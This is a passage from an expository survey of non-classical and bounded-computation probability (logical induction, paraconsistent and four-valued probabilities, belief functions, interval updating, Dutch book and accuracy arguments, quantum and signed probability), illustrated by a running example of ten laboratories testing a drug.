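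But the criterion puts no constraint on any finite period. One could replace the prices of the first billion days with arbitrary numbers and the criterion would still hold, because a trader's gains over those days are finite. No record of a system's credences, however long, can therefore show that the system meets the criterion or that it fails. No polynomial-time program can compute the prices either, because they must prevent exploitation by every polynomial-time trader, however large the exponent in its time limit. The published algorithm finds its approximate fixed points by brute-force search, which makes it far too slow to use. Logical induction shows that a computable method can handle unproved claims well in the long run, but a tester can't use the criterion to judge the credences a system reports today.

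### Limits on what computable credences can learn

Some reasonable goals for credences conflict even in the long run. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a computer can check it for any given number. If a statement of this form is true, one might want credence in it to approach 1 as the computer verifies more cases. Will Sawin and Abram Demski (2013) studied this goal in *Computable Probability Distributions Which Converge on Believing True Π1 Sentences Will Disbelieve True Π2 Sentences*. A Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, says that a checkable condition holds for every number, and a Π2 sentence says that for every x there is some y for which a checkable condition holds.

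If a program's credences converge, are coherent in the limit, and approach 1 for every true Π1 statement, then for any positive number, some true Π2 statement has a limiting credence below it. When a Π2 statement is false, there is some x for which every y fails. "Every y fails for this x" is then a true Π1 statement, so its credence approaches 1, and coherence forces the credence in the Π2 statement towards 0. Now suppose every true Π2 statement had a limiting credence of at least 0.01. A program could then classify a Π2 statement as true whenever its current credence is above 0.005, and as false otherwise. Its answers might be wrong for a while, but it would eventually settle on the right one for every Π2 statement. Logicians have proved that no program can do that, so some true Π2 statement must have a limiting credence below 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive number.

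P ≠ NP is itself a Π2 statement, since it means that for every program and every polynomial time limit there is an input on which the program fails to solve satisfiability in time. The theorem doesn't identify which true statements such a reasoner would come to disbelieve, so it's no evidence about P ≠ NP in particular. The theorem doesn't apply to logical induction, because logical induction doesn't approach certainty in every true Π1 statement. If the axioms can't prove such a statement, the probability it assigns stays below 1 however many cases are checked and found to hold.

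### A real norm or a lowered standard

A critic can say that a system described as "coherent as far as it has checked" is still incoherent. For example, a system that assigns probability 0.5 to each of three mutually exclusive claims passes every pairwise check, but it would lose money in every possible world if it bet on all three at those odds.

Accuracy gives a partial answer. Suppose the system had given the three runners 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Every pair sums to more than 1, and the nearest credences that pass all the pairwise checks are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The system is still incoherent after this repair, but its squared error falls from 0.89 to 0.75 if the first runner wins, and by more in every other world. Dragonevskiy proves that the same holds on every rung of the ladder. The proof reuses the nearest-point argument, which works because any actual world passes all the local checks. A system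 with only enough computation for pairwise checks therefore has good reason to correct the violations it finds, whether or not it can ever reach full coherence.

This doesn't settle how much checking a system should do. If the standard covers only what the system has detected, a system can meet it by detecting nothing, and the critic is right. The standard constrains a system when someone else sets the limit in advance, for example all groups of three claims linked by a stated rule, or all bets a given program can find in an hour. A system can fail such a test, and testers can use it to compare two systems.

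The right limit depends on who might exploit the mistakes. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before publication. In that time, anyone who had the algorithm could have sold tickets on ETH at $0.70 without risk. A probability of 70% could still be reasonable for a mathematician without access to the algorithm, but a system likely to bet against the strongest models needs a stricter limit than one that answers students' questions.

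Checking credences for coherence also uses computation that could be spent on other work. Williams's 25%, 70% and 80% are coherent, so comparing them could not have revealed that the first two should be 0. Researchers learned that from an algorithm. To reach accurate credences about mathematics, a system may do better to spend most of its time looking for proofs.

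## Probability logics for missing and conflicting evidence

A system can be short of evidence as well as computation, and the evidence it has may conflict. Suppose ten laboratories test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Five report only that it does, and two report only that it doesn't. One has a faulty monitor and reports both results. The other two report nothing, because their equipment broke down or their patients stopped taking the drug. Childers, Majer and Milne (2021), in *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery*, use failures like these to explain why a laboratory might judge a claim true, false, both or neither.

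Let A be the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, and give each of the ten laboratories a weight of 0.1. Five laboratories have evidence only for A, two have evidence only against it, one has evidence both for and against it, and two have none. Let P(A) be the total weight of the laboratories with evidence for A, and P(not A) the total weight of those with evidence against it. Then P(A) = 0.6 and P(not A) = 0.3. One laboratory has evidence for both A and not A, so P(A and not A) = 0.1, and eight have evidence for at least one, so P(A or not A) = 0.8. No classical probability distribution fits these values, because it must assign 0 to "A and not A" and 1 to "A or not A".

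A single classical credence of 0.5 in A would not show whether the laboratories disagreed or had never tested the drug. Conflict is also a problem for classical logic itself, in which a contradiction implies every claim, so a database that lists both A and "not A" as facts also implies false claims about unrelated subjects. Several logicians have responded by changing the logic while keeping as much of probability theory as they can.

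### Weakening the logic and keeping the addition rule

Weatherson, in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, gives a general recipe. Choose a logic, and require that its logical truths have probability 1 and that any claim implying everything has probability 0. If one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as probable. Finally, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A or B) + P(A and B). With classical logic, these conditions give ordinary probability. Putting "not A" in place of B gives

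P(A) + P(not A) = P(A or not A) + P(A and not A).

In classical logic, the right-hand side is 1 + 0. The first term can be less than 1 in intuitionistic logic, and the second can be greater than 0 in paraconsistent logic. A four-valued logic allows both.

Intuitionistic logic comes from a school of mathematics that requires a proof to assert a claim. "A or not A" is not a logical truth in this logic, because mathematicians may have neither a proof nor a refutation of A. Weatherson applies the idea to credences through bets that pay only when someone finds out who won. In a murder case that may never be resolved, a ticket on the suspect's guilt might pay $1 plus interest from the day of purchase, so that waiting costs the buyer nothing. The buyer can still reasonably offer less than $0.50 for this ticket and less than $0.50 for one on innocence, since it is possible that neither will ever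 pay. Weatherson also proves a betting theorem for such credences.

Likewise, a ticket on "A or B" pays only once a ticket on A or a ticket on B would pay. "Not A" holds at a stage of inquiry if no later stage can establish A. "Not not A" can be more probable than A, because someone may show that A cannot be refuted but still not establish A.

Intuitionistic logic cannot represent the laboratory that reports both results, because contradictions still have probability 0. If that laboratory withdraws its report, three laboratories have no result, so P(A) = 0.5, P(not A) = 0.2 and P(A or not A) = 0.7. For a drug that nobody has tested, all three probabilities can be 0.

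A logic is paracomplete if "A or not A" can fail in it. In *Paracomplete Probabilities*, Basu and Jain (2026) study a paracomplete logic with an extra operator for missing evidence. Its logical truths include "A, or not A, or evidence about A is missing". If A has a probability of 0.5 and "not A" has a probability of 0.2, the claim that evidence about A is missing must have a probability of at least 0.3. That probability can be higher, since evidence for A may exist but be inconclusive.

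A critic can accept Weatherson's prices and keep classical logic by treating a ticket that pays only when someone discovers A as a bet on the claim "someone will discover A". Both this claim and "someone will discover that A is false" could be false, so their classical probabilities can sum to 0.7. The argument for intuitionistic probability is stronger for people who already think that truth or belief can't go beyond the available evidence, and Weatherson mainly addresses them.

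### Giving a contradiction positive probability

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. Bueno-Soler and Carnielli (2016), in *Paraconsistent Probabilities*, apply the same conditions to a paraconsistent logic in which "A or not A" is still a logical truth. The equation above then becomes

P(A and not A) = P(A) + P(not A) − 1.

This logic cannot represent the two silent laboratories, because it requires every case to support A or "not A". Leaving them out gives P(A) = 6/8 = 0.75 and P(not A) = 3/8 = 0.375. The contradiction has probability 0.125, the weight of the laboratory with the faulty monitor.

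The law of total probability needs a correction to avoid counting that laboratory twice:

P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A) − P(B and A and not A).

Suppose four of the eight laboratories have evidence for B, the claim that the drug causes headaches. Two of the four have evidence only for A, one has evidence only against A, and one is the laboratory that reports both. So P(B) = 3/8 + 2/8 − 1/8 = 4/8. The correction also affects Bayes' rule, which divides by P(B). The probability of A given B is (3/8) / (4/8) = 0.75, but using the uncorrected 5/8 would give 0.6.

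Bueno-Soler and Carnielli's logic can also express "A is consistent", which has probability 2 − P(A) − P(not A). In the example this is 0.875, for the seven laboratories without a conflict. Classical reasoning applies wherever A is consistent, so "A, and not A, and A is consistent" has probability 0. A reasoner can therefore allow a contradiction about the drug while ruling out contradictions about arithmetic.

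### Four kinds of evidence

Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed a logic that handles both missing and conflicting evidence. They had in mind a computer that receives information from several sources, some unreliable. The logic keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it. Evidence for A counts as evidence against "not A", and evidence against A counts as evidence for "not A". A source supports "A and B" if it supports both parts, and opposes it if it opposes either part. A source supports "A or B" if it supports either part, and opposes it if it opposes both.

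Under these rules, combining a claim that has conflicting evidence with one that has no evidence can give oddly clear results. Suppose a laboratory has evidence both for and against A, and none about B. It then has evidence against "A and B", because it has evidence against A, and no evidence for "A and B", because it has none for B. It also has evidence for "A or B" and none against it.

Dunn extended this logic to probability in 2010 by giving each claim four weights, for evidence only in favour, only against, both and neither. He calculated the weights of a conjunction directly from those of its parts, and his formulas make P(A and B) equal to P(A) × P(B). Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020) point out in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* that this treats all claims as independent, so a system that followed Dunn's rule could never learn anything about one claim from another. In the example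 of snow and late buses, the rule would lower the probability of both from 0.4 to 0.3, and news of snow would no longer make a late bus more likely.

Klein and colleagues therefore keep the four weights but drop the product rule. They require only that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that a claim is never more probable than one it implies in Belnap and Dunn's logic, and that probabilities satisfy the addition rule. If six of the ten laboratories support A and six support B, between two and six support both, so P(A and B) can lie anywhere between the Fréchet bounds of 0.2 and 0.6. Dunn's product rule always gives 0.36.

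Klein and colleagues also prove that one probability for every claim, including contradictions, contains the same information as four weights for every claim. For example, the weight of evidence only for A is P(A) − P(A and not A) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The weight of missing evidence is

1 − P(A) − P(not A) + P(A and not A) = 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2.

But P(A) = 0.6 alone does not determine either weight, so a system that reports only this number still does not show how much of the evidence conflicts.

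Conditional probability again works without the product rule, but learning A can now mean two things. If a reasoner learns only that there is evidence for A, it excludes the laboratories without such evidence. The remaining weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so P(A) rises to 1 and P(not A) falls from 0.3 to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. If the reasoner learns that there is evidence for A and none against it, P(not A) falls to 0.

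The drawback of this flexibility is that the axioms rule out very little. Klein and colleagues note that assigning 0.5 to every claim satisfies them all, even though it gives "A and not A" the same probability as "A or not A". Checking a set of probabilities also involves more cases. Each basic claim has four possible states instead of two, so forty unlinked claims have about 10²⁴ combinations instead of about 10¹².

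### Marking evidence as reliable

A hospital might want to treat a large, careful trial differently from a small one. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) extends the four-valued approach with an operator that marks the evidence about a claim as reliable. Conflicting or missing evidence can't be marked, so the operator splits only the purely positive and purely negative categories, which makes six categories in all. For example, a reviewer might mark three of the five purely positive reports and one of the two purely negative ones.

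| Evidence about A | Marked reliable | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Only for | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Only against | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | not allowed | 0.1 |
| Neither | not allowed | 0.2 |

The marks don't change the evidence, so the four original probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. The system can now also give probabilities to claims about reliability. "The evidence about A is reliable" has probability 0.4, "A, reliably" has 0.3, and "not A, reliably" has 0.1. Someone who acts only on reliable evidence would compare 0.3 with 0.1, a ratio of three to one, whereas the full evidence gives two to one.

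The marks on a compound claim depend on the marks on its parts. A conjunction is reliably false if either part is, but reliably true only if both parts are. Let B be the claim that the drug is safe for children, and suppose no laboratory has examined it. Then no laboratory has evidence for "A and B", so its probability is 0. Three laboratories have evidence against A and therefore against "A and B", so the negation of "A and B" has probability 0.3, of which 0.1 is reliable.

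The six-valued logic also has a second, classical negation, which holds wherever there is no evidence for A. Its probability is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the probability of "not A" is 0.3. A report could use the two negations to distinguish a drug that hasn't been shown to work from one that has been shown not to work.

Borja Macías and colleagues use "reliable" to mean that the reasoner is unwilling to revise an opinion. They give the example of a mathematician who may not know whether a conjecture is true, but knows that it is either true or false and not both, and that a proof would settle the matter for good. When the evidence about A is reliable with probability 1, P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 and behave classically.

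This interpretation suits mathematics better than medicine, because a laboratory that looked reliable may later find an error in its data. The operator also only records which reports someone has judged reliable, so its user must still work out how to judge reliability, which is the hardest question.

### Belief functions and intervals

In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer instead kept classical logic and gave up the addition rule. In their theory, weight can go to a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. The belief in a claim is the total weight on sets that imply it. For the drug, the 0.2 from the silent laboratories goes to "A or not A" and adds nothing to the belief in A or the belief in not A.

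A contradiction can't receive any weight, so Dempster's rule for combining sources discards conflicting weight and scales up the rest. Here it would drop the 0.1 and divide everything else by 0.9. The belief in A becomes 0.56 and the belief in "not A" becomes 0.22. These sum to only 0.78, although exactly one of the two claims must be true and the belief in "A or not A" is 1.

Weatherson thinks there is no need to give up the addition rule. The supposed counterexamples are cases where a claim and its negation both seem to deserve low credence, and intuitionistic probability allows that while keeping the rule. But it does this by giving "A or not A" a probability below 1. Few doctors doubt that an untested drug either lowers blood pressure or doesn't, so belief functions may describe their opinion better.

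Discarding conflict can produce badly wrong results when sources conflict heavily. Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining the same patient. One gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, and the other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards 0.9999 of the combined weight and assigns the tumour a belief of 1, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. A possible remedy is to use an underlying logic that can represent conflict. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) combines belief functions with the four-valued Belnap–Dunn logic.

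Peter Walley's theory gives each claim an interval of probabilities. The lower limit is the highest price at which someone would buy a ticket on the claim, and the upper limit is the lowest price at which they would sell one. At prices in between, they may decline to do either. If the laboratories with conflicting or missing results count as undecided, the interval for A runs from 0.5 to 0.8, and the interval for "not A" runs from 0.2 to 0.5. "A or not A" still has probability exactly 1, because every probability distribution within these limits assigns it 1.

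The width of 0.3 combines one conflicting report with two missing ones. Counting the conflicting report as support for both A and not A makes the problem worse. P(A) must then be at least 0.6 and P(not A) at least 0.3, so the interval for P(A) shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7, as if the faulty monitor had made the evidence more precise. If one of the silent laboratories also reported both results, the lower limits would rise to 0.7 and 0.4, which no probability distribution can satisfy because they add up to more than 1. Intervals therefore represent missing evidence well but conflicting evidence poorly.

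### Keeping ordinary probability

Defenders of classical probability can reply that the 0.6 in the example measures evidence rather than the probability that the drug works. They can record the conflict in claims about what the sources reported. "The eighth laboratory reported that the drug works" and "the eighth laboratory reported that it doesn't" can both be true, so a system can consistently give each a credence near 1. The claim that the drug works then gets an ordinary probability that takes all the reports into account.

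Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a separate step before training the Predictor at the core of Scientist AI. This step would turn most texts into records of who claimed what, and when. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proved statements, and hypotheses whose probability the Predictor has to estimate would take the plain factual form.

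To calculate the probability that the drug works, we need a model of the laboratories. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of working before anyone tests it, and that each laboratory's report is independent of the others once we know whether the drug works. Suppose also that a purely positive report is 2.5 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, that a purely negative report is 2.5 times as likely if it doesn't work as if it does, and that a conflicting or missing report is equally likely either way. Five positive and two negative reports then give odds of 2.5³, or about 15.6 to 1, that the drug works, which is a probability of 0.94.

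The answer depends heavily on these assumptions. If all five positive reports came from one shared set of patients and count as one, the odds are 2.5 / 2.5² = 0.4 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.29. If the five reports are independent but laboratories are twice as likely to report nothing when a drug fails as when it works, each silence halves the odds. With the other ratios unchanged, the probability is then about 0.80. In the four-valued system, P(A) is 0.6 in all three cases. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know which case applies, so the classical approach has a clear advantage if anyone can estimate the ratios.

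Often nobody can, and the classical answer may then look more exact than it is. Sorting texts into claims and facts is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this step and recommend treating most texts as someone's claim, but they give no finished algorithm. Users who see only a classical credence of 0.5 in A still can't tell whether A is disputed or unexamined. That difference lies in the system's other credences, such as those about who reported what, so users need to see some of these too.

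The two approaches can be used together. Klein and colleagues prove that every four-valued probability comes from an ordinary probability distribution over states of the evidence. The 0.6 can therefore be read as the classical probability that a randomly chosen laboratory has evidence for A. The four weights then summarise the reports, and a Bayesian calculation can combine them with a model of the sources to estimate how likely the drug is to work.

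The case for the newer logics is still theoretical. Weatherson, Bueno-Soler and Carnielli, Klein and colleagues, and Borja Macías and colleagues support their systems with proofs and small examples rather than experiments on AI systems. Engineers have more practical experience with belief functions, which they have long used to combine readings from several sensors.

A simple experiment could ask the language model used as a fact-checker, which gave 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, for the probability that both are true. Under the addition rule, four-valued probability allows these numbers only if that contradiction has a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives it 0, its credences break the rules of every system described here. If the model gives it 0.3, the answer may reflect a real conflict among its sources, or the model may handle "not" badly. The tester could then ask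 which sources disagree and check whether those sources exist.

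## Which classical guarantees fail under non-classical probability

In the ten laboratories' reports, A, the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, had a probability of 0.6, and "not A" had a probability of 0.3. Under classical rules, an opponent can exploit a system with these credences by buying two tickets from it for $0.90 in total, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if "not A" is true. The opponent collects $1 and keeps $0.10. This argument assumes that exactly one ticket pays. A logic that allows missing or conflicting evidence drops that assumption, and several other classical guarantees depend on similar assumptions.

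### Sure loss

Childers and colleagues settle bets by what laboratories report. A ticket on A pays if a laboratory reports A true, even if it also reports A false. If someone draws one of the ten laboratories at random to settle the bets, tickets on A and "not A" pay $0.60 and $0.30 on average, so the system's prices are fair. An opponent who pays $0.90 for both tickets loses all of it if the laboratory drawn reports A neither true nor false.

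One theorem covers both ways of settling. A valuation lists what every ticket pays in one possible state. Credences avoid a Dutch book exactly when they lie in the convex hull of the permitted valuations, which is the set of their weighted averages. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) applies a general proof of the Dutch book argument to modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics. *Betting on Quantum Objects* (Steeger, 2017) states a version that Jan Kühr and Daniele Mundici proved in 2007. This version allows infinitely many valuations, provided that the set of valuations contains its own limits. The safe credences are then those in the closed convex hull, which includes the limits of the averages.

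The condition on limits is necessary. Suppose a ticket could pay $1/2, $1/3, $1/4 and so on, but never $0. A system with credence 0 gives the ticket away and loses money in every state, even though the possible payouts get arbitrarily close to $0.

If A and "not A" can each pay or not pay independently, the hull is the whole square between 0 and 1, so no pair of credences in these two claims allows a Dutch book. Compound claims restore some constraints. Suppose the system keeps its credences of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in "not A", but also keeps the classical values of 1 for "A or not A" and 0 for "A and not A". An opponent sells it the tickets on the two compounds for $1 and buys its tickets on A and "not A" for $0.90. The payouts cancel in all four evidence states, so the opponent keeps $0.10. A system that mixes the rules of two logics can therefore face a certain loss under either way of settling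 the bets.

The theorem also assumes that credences are fair prices, which is less obvious when claims can be partly true. *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions* (Milne, 2009) uses bets whose payouts vary with intermediate truth values. Suppose a ticket on x pays $12 if x is true, $6 if it is half-true and nothing if it is false. Under this assumption, a credence of 1/3 in x makes $4 the fair price. But if 1/3 is the system's confidence that x is fully true, the expected payout can be anything from $4 to $8, depending on how the remaining 2/3 is divided between "false" and "half-true".

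Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) make this objection with an example in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*. A system gives x a credence of 1/3, "x and y" 1/4, "x and not y" 1/4, and the conjunction of x, "not x", y and "not y" 1/12. In the logic of half-truths, the credences in "x and y" and "x and not y" should add up to the same total as the other two, but the totals are 1/2 and 5/12. An opponent who trades $12 tickets with the system at the matching prices can gain $1 whatever happens. Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that this shows any irrationality, because the system had no reason to accept $4 for the ticket on x. They propose giving each claim a separate credence for each truth value. If the credences that x is true, half-true and false are 1/3 each, the fair price of its ticket is $6. The four evidence weights for the drug already have this form, so the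 objection has less force there.

### Accuracy

Joyce's accuracy argument generalises similarly. Williams's *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) drops the assumption that truth values are classical and concludes that rational credences are always weighted averages of truth-value assignments. *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls* (2016) bases both the betting and accuracy arguments on the same fact about convex hulls, so an objection to the choice of valuations applies to both.

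In the drug example, if A must be either true or false, moving the credences in A and not-A from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the squared error by 0.005 in both cases. But if accuracy means closeness to the state of the evidence, the same move raises the error from 0.45 to 0.545 when there is no evidence either way, so the original pair is no longer worse in every state.

Measuring accuracy in this way requires a number for every truth status. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, calls this number the status's cognitive load, meaning the credence that an omniscient agent would have in a claim with that status. His example is Patchy, a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, their load might be 0. If they are half-true it is 1/2, and if they are both true and false it is 1. Someone certain that Patchy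 is borderline should then use that load as their credence in "Patchy is red", "Patchy is not red", their conjunction and their disjunction. Each of the three credences is perfectly accurate given the load it matches, so we can't use the accuracy argument to choose between them.

Some philosophers reject assigning numbers to truth statuses. Tim Maudlin, for example, uses a logic with a third truth status but denies that any particular credence is right for claims with that status. The betting and accuracy arguments can also conflict. If the right credence in a half-true claim is 1/2 but a ticket on it pays nothing, someone with a credence of 1/2 in "A and not A" can be perfectly accurate and still lose the $0.50 they spend on a ticket that never pays.

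People can also reasonably be unsure which logic is right. Suppose a claim is true in every world that one logic allows and false in every world that another allows. Someone who divides their credence equally between the logics should give the claim 1/2, but the credence must be 1 under the first logic and 0 under the second. Williams suggests pooling the valuations that the person considers possible. The resulting rules are weak, but the classical rules hold again once the person conditions on the classical valuations.

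### Sums, contradictions and excluded middle

The table compares what different systems allow.

| System | P(A) + P(not A) | P(A and not A) | P(A or not A) | Addition rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| Intuitionistic | at most 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | holds |
| Paraconsistent, with excluded middle | at least 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | holds |
| Four-valued | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | holds |
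| Half-truths | 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | holds |
| Belief functions | at most 1 | 0 | 1 | can fail |

Belief functions fit this scheme because they are the weighted averages of truth values under supervaluationism, another theory of vagueness. Supervaluationism counts a claim as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the language precise. "Patchy is red or not red" is true on all of them, so it gets credence 1, even though someone certain that Patchy is borderline gives credence 0 to both "Patchy is red" and "Patchy is not red."

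In all six systems, a claim is never more probable than one it implies, provided "implies" means that the second claim's value is never lower than the first's. The rule is therefore a useful test for a system whose logic is in dispute.

Classical probability also guarantees that any two claims can be ranked by probability. Negri gives each claim a pair of numbers, the probability of the claim and the probability of its negation. One claim ranks at least as high as another only if its own probability is at least as large and the probability of its negation is no larger. A claim with the pair (0.6, 0.3) therefore cannot be ranked against one with (0.5, 0.2). A program that must accept the more probable of the two needs another rule.

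### Learning something new

Classically, learning A changes the credence in B to P(A and B) / P(A). Childers and colleagues give a betting argument for the same formula in four-valued logic, using bets that are called off unless A is reported true. The formula can break down with half-truths. Suppose A, "not A" and "A and not A" all have probability 0.5. When someone learns A, the formula raises the contradiction's probability to 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, but no contradiction in this system can have a probability above 0.5.

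Williams therefore multiplies the weight of each world by the truth value of A in that world, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This always produces permitted credences, and a version of Bayes' theorem survives. But someone who is certain that A is half-true still gives A only 0.5 after learning A. Learning A a second time can also change credences again. If a person divides their credence equally between worlds where A is true and worlds where it is half-true, P(A) rises from 0.75 to 0.83 after they learn A once, and to 0.90 after they learn it again.

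Probability intervals keep classical logic, but they too have several updating rules. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares three of them, using the three prisoners puzzle among other examples. One prisoner, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the others who will be executed. If the first prisoner will be paroled, the guard can name either of the others, and nobody knows how the guard would choose.

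Let q be the probability that the guard names the second prisoner if the first is to be paroled. The guard names the second prisoner with probability (1 + q)/3, and the joint probability of this answer and the first prisoner's parole is q/3. Given this answer, the first prisoner's chance of parole is q/(1 + q), which lies between 0 and 1/2. The generalised Bayes rule gives that whole range. Dempster's rule calculates an upper limit by dividing the largest joint probability by the largest probability of the answer. The geometric rule calculates a lower limit by dividing the smallest joint probability by the smallest probability of the answer.

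| Updating rule | Chance of parole before | After either answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 1/3 | 0 |

With exact probabilities, the chance of parole before the guard answers must be an average of the chances after each of his two possible answers, so the answers can't both raise it or both lower it. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule break this guarantee. An opponent can buy a ticket on parole for $0.33, wait for the guard to speak, and sell it back to a follower of Dempster's rule for $0.50. Against a follower of the geometric rule, the opponent sells the ticket first and gets it back for nothing after the guard speaks.

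The generalised Bayes rule avoids this sure loss, but here it turns an exact probability into a wide interval whatever the guard says, an effect called dilation. Gong and Meng give a more extreme example, a trial in which a fair draw assigns two treatments to two patients, Oreta and Tang, one each. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is exactly 1/2, by symmetry. Afterwards, the interval runs from 0 to 1 whichever treatment Oreta gets. If the probability is x under one assignment, it is 1 − x under the other. Before the draw, these average to 1/2 for any x, but afterwards only one of them applies, and x is unknown.

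Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose someone offers a $1 ticket on Oreta for $0.40. A cautious buyer, who pays no more than the lower limit, would accept before the draw but refuse after hearing the result, and so would pay a few cents not to hear it before deciding.

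Defenders of intervals can reply that the 1/2 came from the fairness of the draw, not from knowledge of the treatments, so the wide interval accurately reflects what is known. Dilation also requires that the evidence leave open some dependence between the two claims, which a user can sometimes rule out. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one reason to explore updating rules that can narrow intervals instead. Gong and Meng also show that neither the generalised Bayes rule nor the geometric rule allows learning from data without prior information, however strong the data are.

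### Claims that nobody can check together

Suppose Ana and Ben each have an instrument that reads high or low, and E is a third claim. An experiment can check any two of Ana's reading, Ben's reading and E, but never all three. Signed probability allows negative values for combinations that nobody can check, as long as every combination that someone can check has an ordinary probability. The numbers in this example are invented.

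| Readings | E true | E false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Ana's high, Ben's low | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Ana's low, Ben's high | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both low | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

An experiment on two of the facts reveals only sums of entries, all of which are between 0 and 1. Ana's and Ben's readings agree with probability 1, so a classical distribution must give "Ana's reading is high and E is true" the same probability as "Ben's reading is high and E is true". These probabilities are 3/8 and 1/4, so no classical distribution fits.

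If someone could check all three facts, an opponent could sell the system a ticket on the claim about Ana for $0.375, buy one on the claim about Ben for $0.25, and get a ticket on "the readings differ" for free. The opponent would keep at least $0.125. This kind of Dutch book is impossible as long as nobody can settle all these bets together.

Quantum mechanics supplies real examples. It represents an electron's spin state by an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer to a question by a direction. By Born's rule, the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's direction. Let "up" be (1, 0) and "right" be (1, 1)/√2. If an electron is prepared in the state "up", asking "up or down?" gives "up" with probability 1. Asking "right or left?" first gives each answer with probability 1/2, and a later "up or down?" then gives "up" with probability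 1/2, whether the first answer was "right" or "left".

The law of total probability would therefore put the chance of "up" at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the chance is 1 if the other measurement isn't made. The order also matters, since the probability of "up" and then "right" is 0.5, while the probability of "right" and then "up" is 0.25. If each electron had fixed values for both measurements, and measuring didn't disturb them, there would be a joint distribution over the values, so the law would hold and the order wouldn't matter.

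Disturbance could still explain the results for a single spin, but the Kochen–Specker theorem is harder to explain away. Steeger presents a proof with 18 yes-or-no questions about two entangled electrons. The questions form nine groups of four, and each question belongs to two groups. The questions in a group can be asked together, and exactly one gets the answer "yes", so the nine groups must contain nine yeses in total. But if each question has the same answer in both its groups, every yes is counted twice and the total must be even. Since nine is odd, no assignment of fixed answers works.

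Order effects alone are weak evidence of anything quantum. A language model may answer a question differently after another question, but a classical model can account for this by conditioning on the earlier question and answer, which are part of the text the language model has read. The quantum projection rule makes the more specific prediction that the probability of giving the same answer to both questions, whether "yes" or "no", does not depend on their order. For the electron above, with "up" and "right" counted as "yes", this probability is 1/2 in both orders.

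Steeger's theorem restores the guarantee against sure loss. Steeger imagines a bookmaker who knows the system's prepared state and pays each ticket its Born-rule value, so a $1 ticket on "right" pays $0.50 for an electron prepared "up". These payouts treat quantum claims as true to a degree. For systems with finitely many dimensions, such as spins, credences in all the claims avoid a Dutch book exactly when they follow Born's rule for some weighting of the possible states. Steeger also considers bets that pay only on measured outcomes, and Born-rule credences avoid sure loss on those bets too.

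The guarantee fails if bets on claims without a definite answer all pay the same fixed amount. For an electron whose spin is certainly "up", the Born rule gives a probability of 0.5 for "right" and about 0.85 for the direction halfway between "up" and "right", so no single payout matches both.

### Agreeing to disagree

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now give a claim different probabilities. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If it is common knowledge between Ana and Ben that Ana gives a claim E probability 3/4, then she gives E that probability in every situation she might be in among the states compatible with their common knowledge. The shared prior's probability for E given that set of states is an average of her probabilities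 in those situations, so it is also 3/4. If Ben's probability for E is common knowledge too, the same reasoning shows that it equals the prior's probability for E given the same set of states, so it must match Ana's.

Adam Brandenburger and colleagues found that with signed probabilities, which can be negative, Aumann's agreement theorem still holds for common knowledge but fails for common certainty. Common certainty requires only that each person assign probability 1 to the other's view, to the other's certainty about their own view, and so on.

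In the table of readings, when both instruments read high, Ana and Ben are each certain that the other's instrument reads high, so each can work out what the other believes. Yet Ana gives E a probability of (3/8) / (1/2) = 3/4, and Ben gives it (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2. In classical probability, an event with probability 0 can't affect either number, because all its parts also have probability 0. Here "Ana's high, Ben's low" has probability 0, but its parts have probabilities 1/8 and −1/8, and only Ana's calculation includes them.

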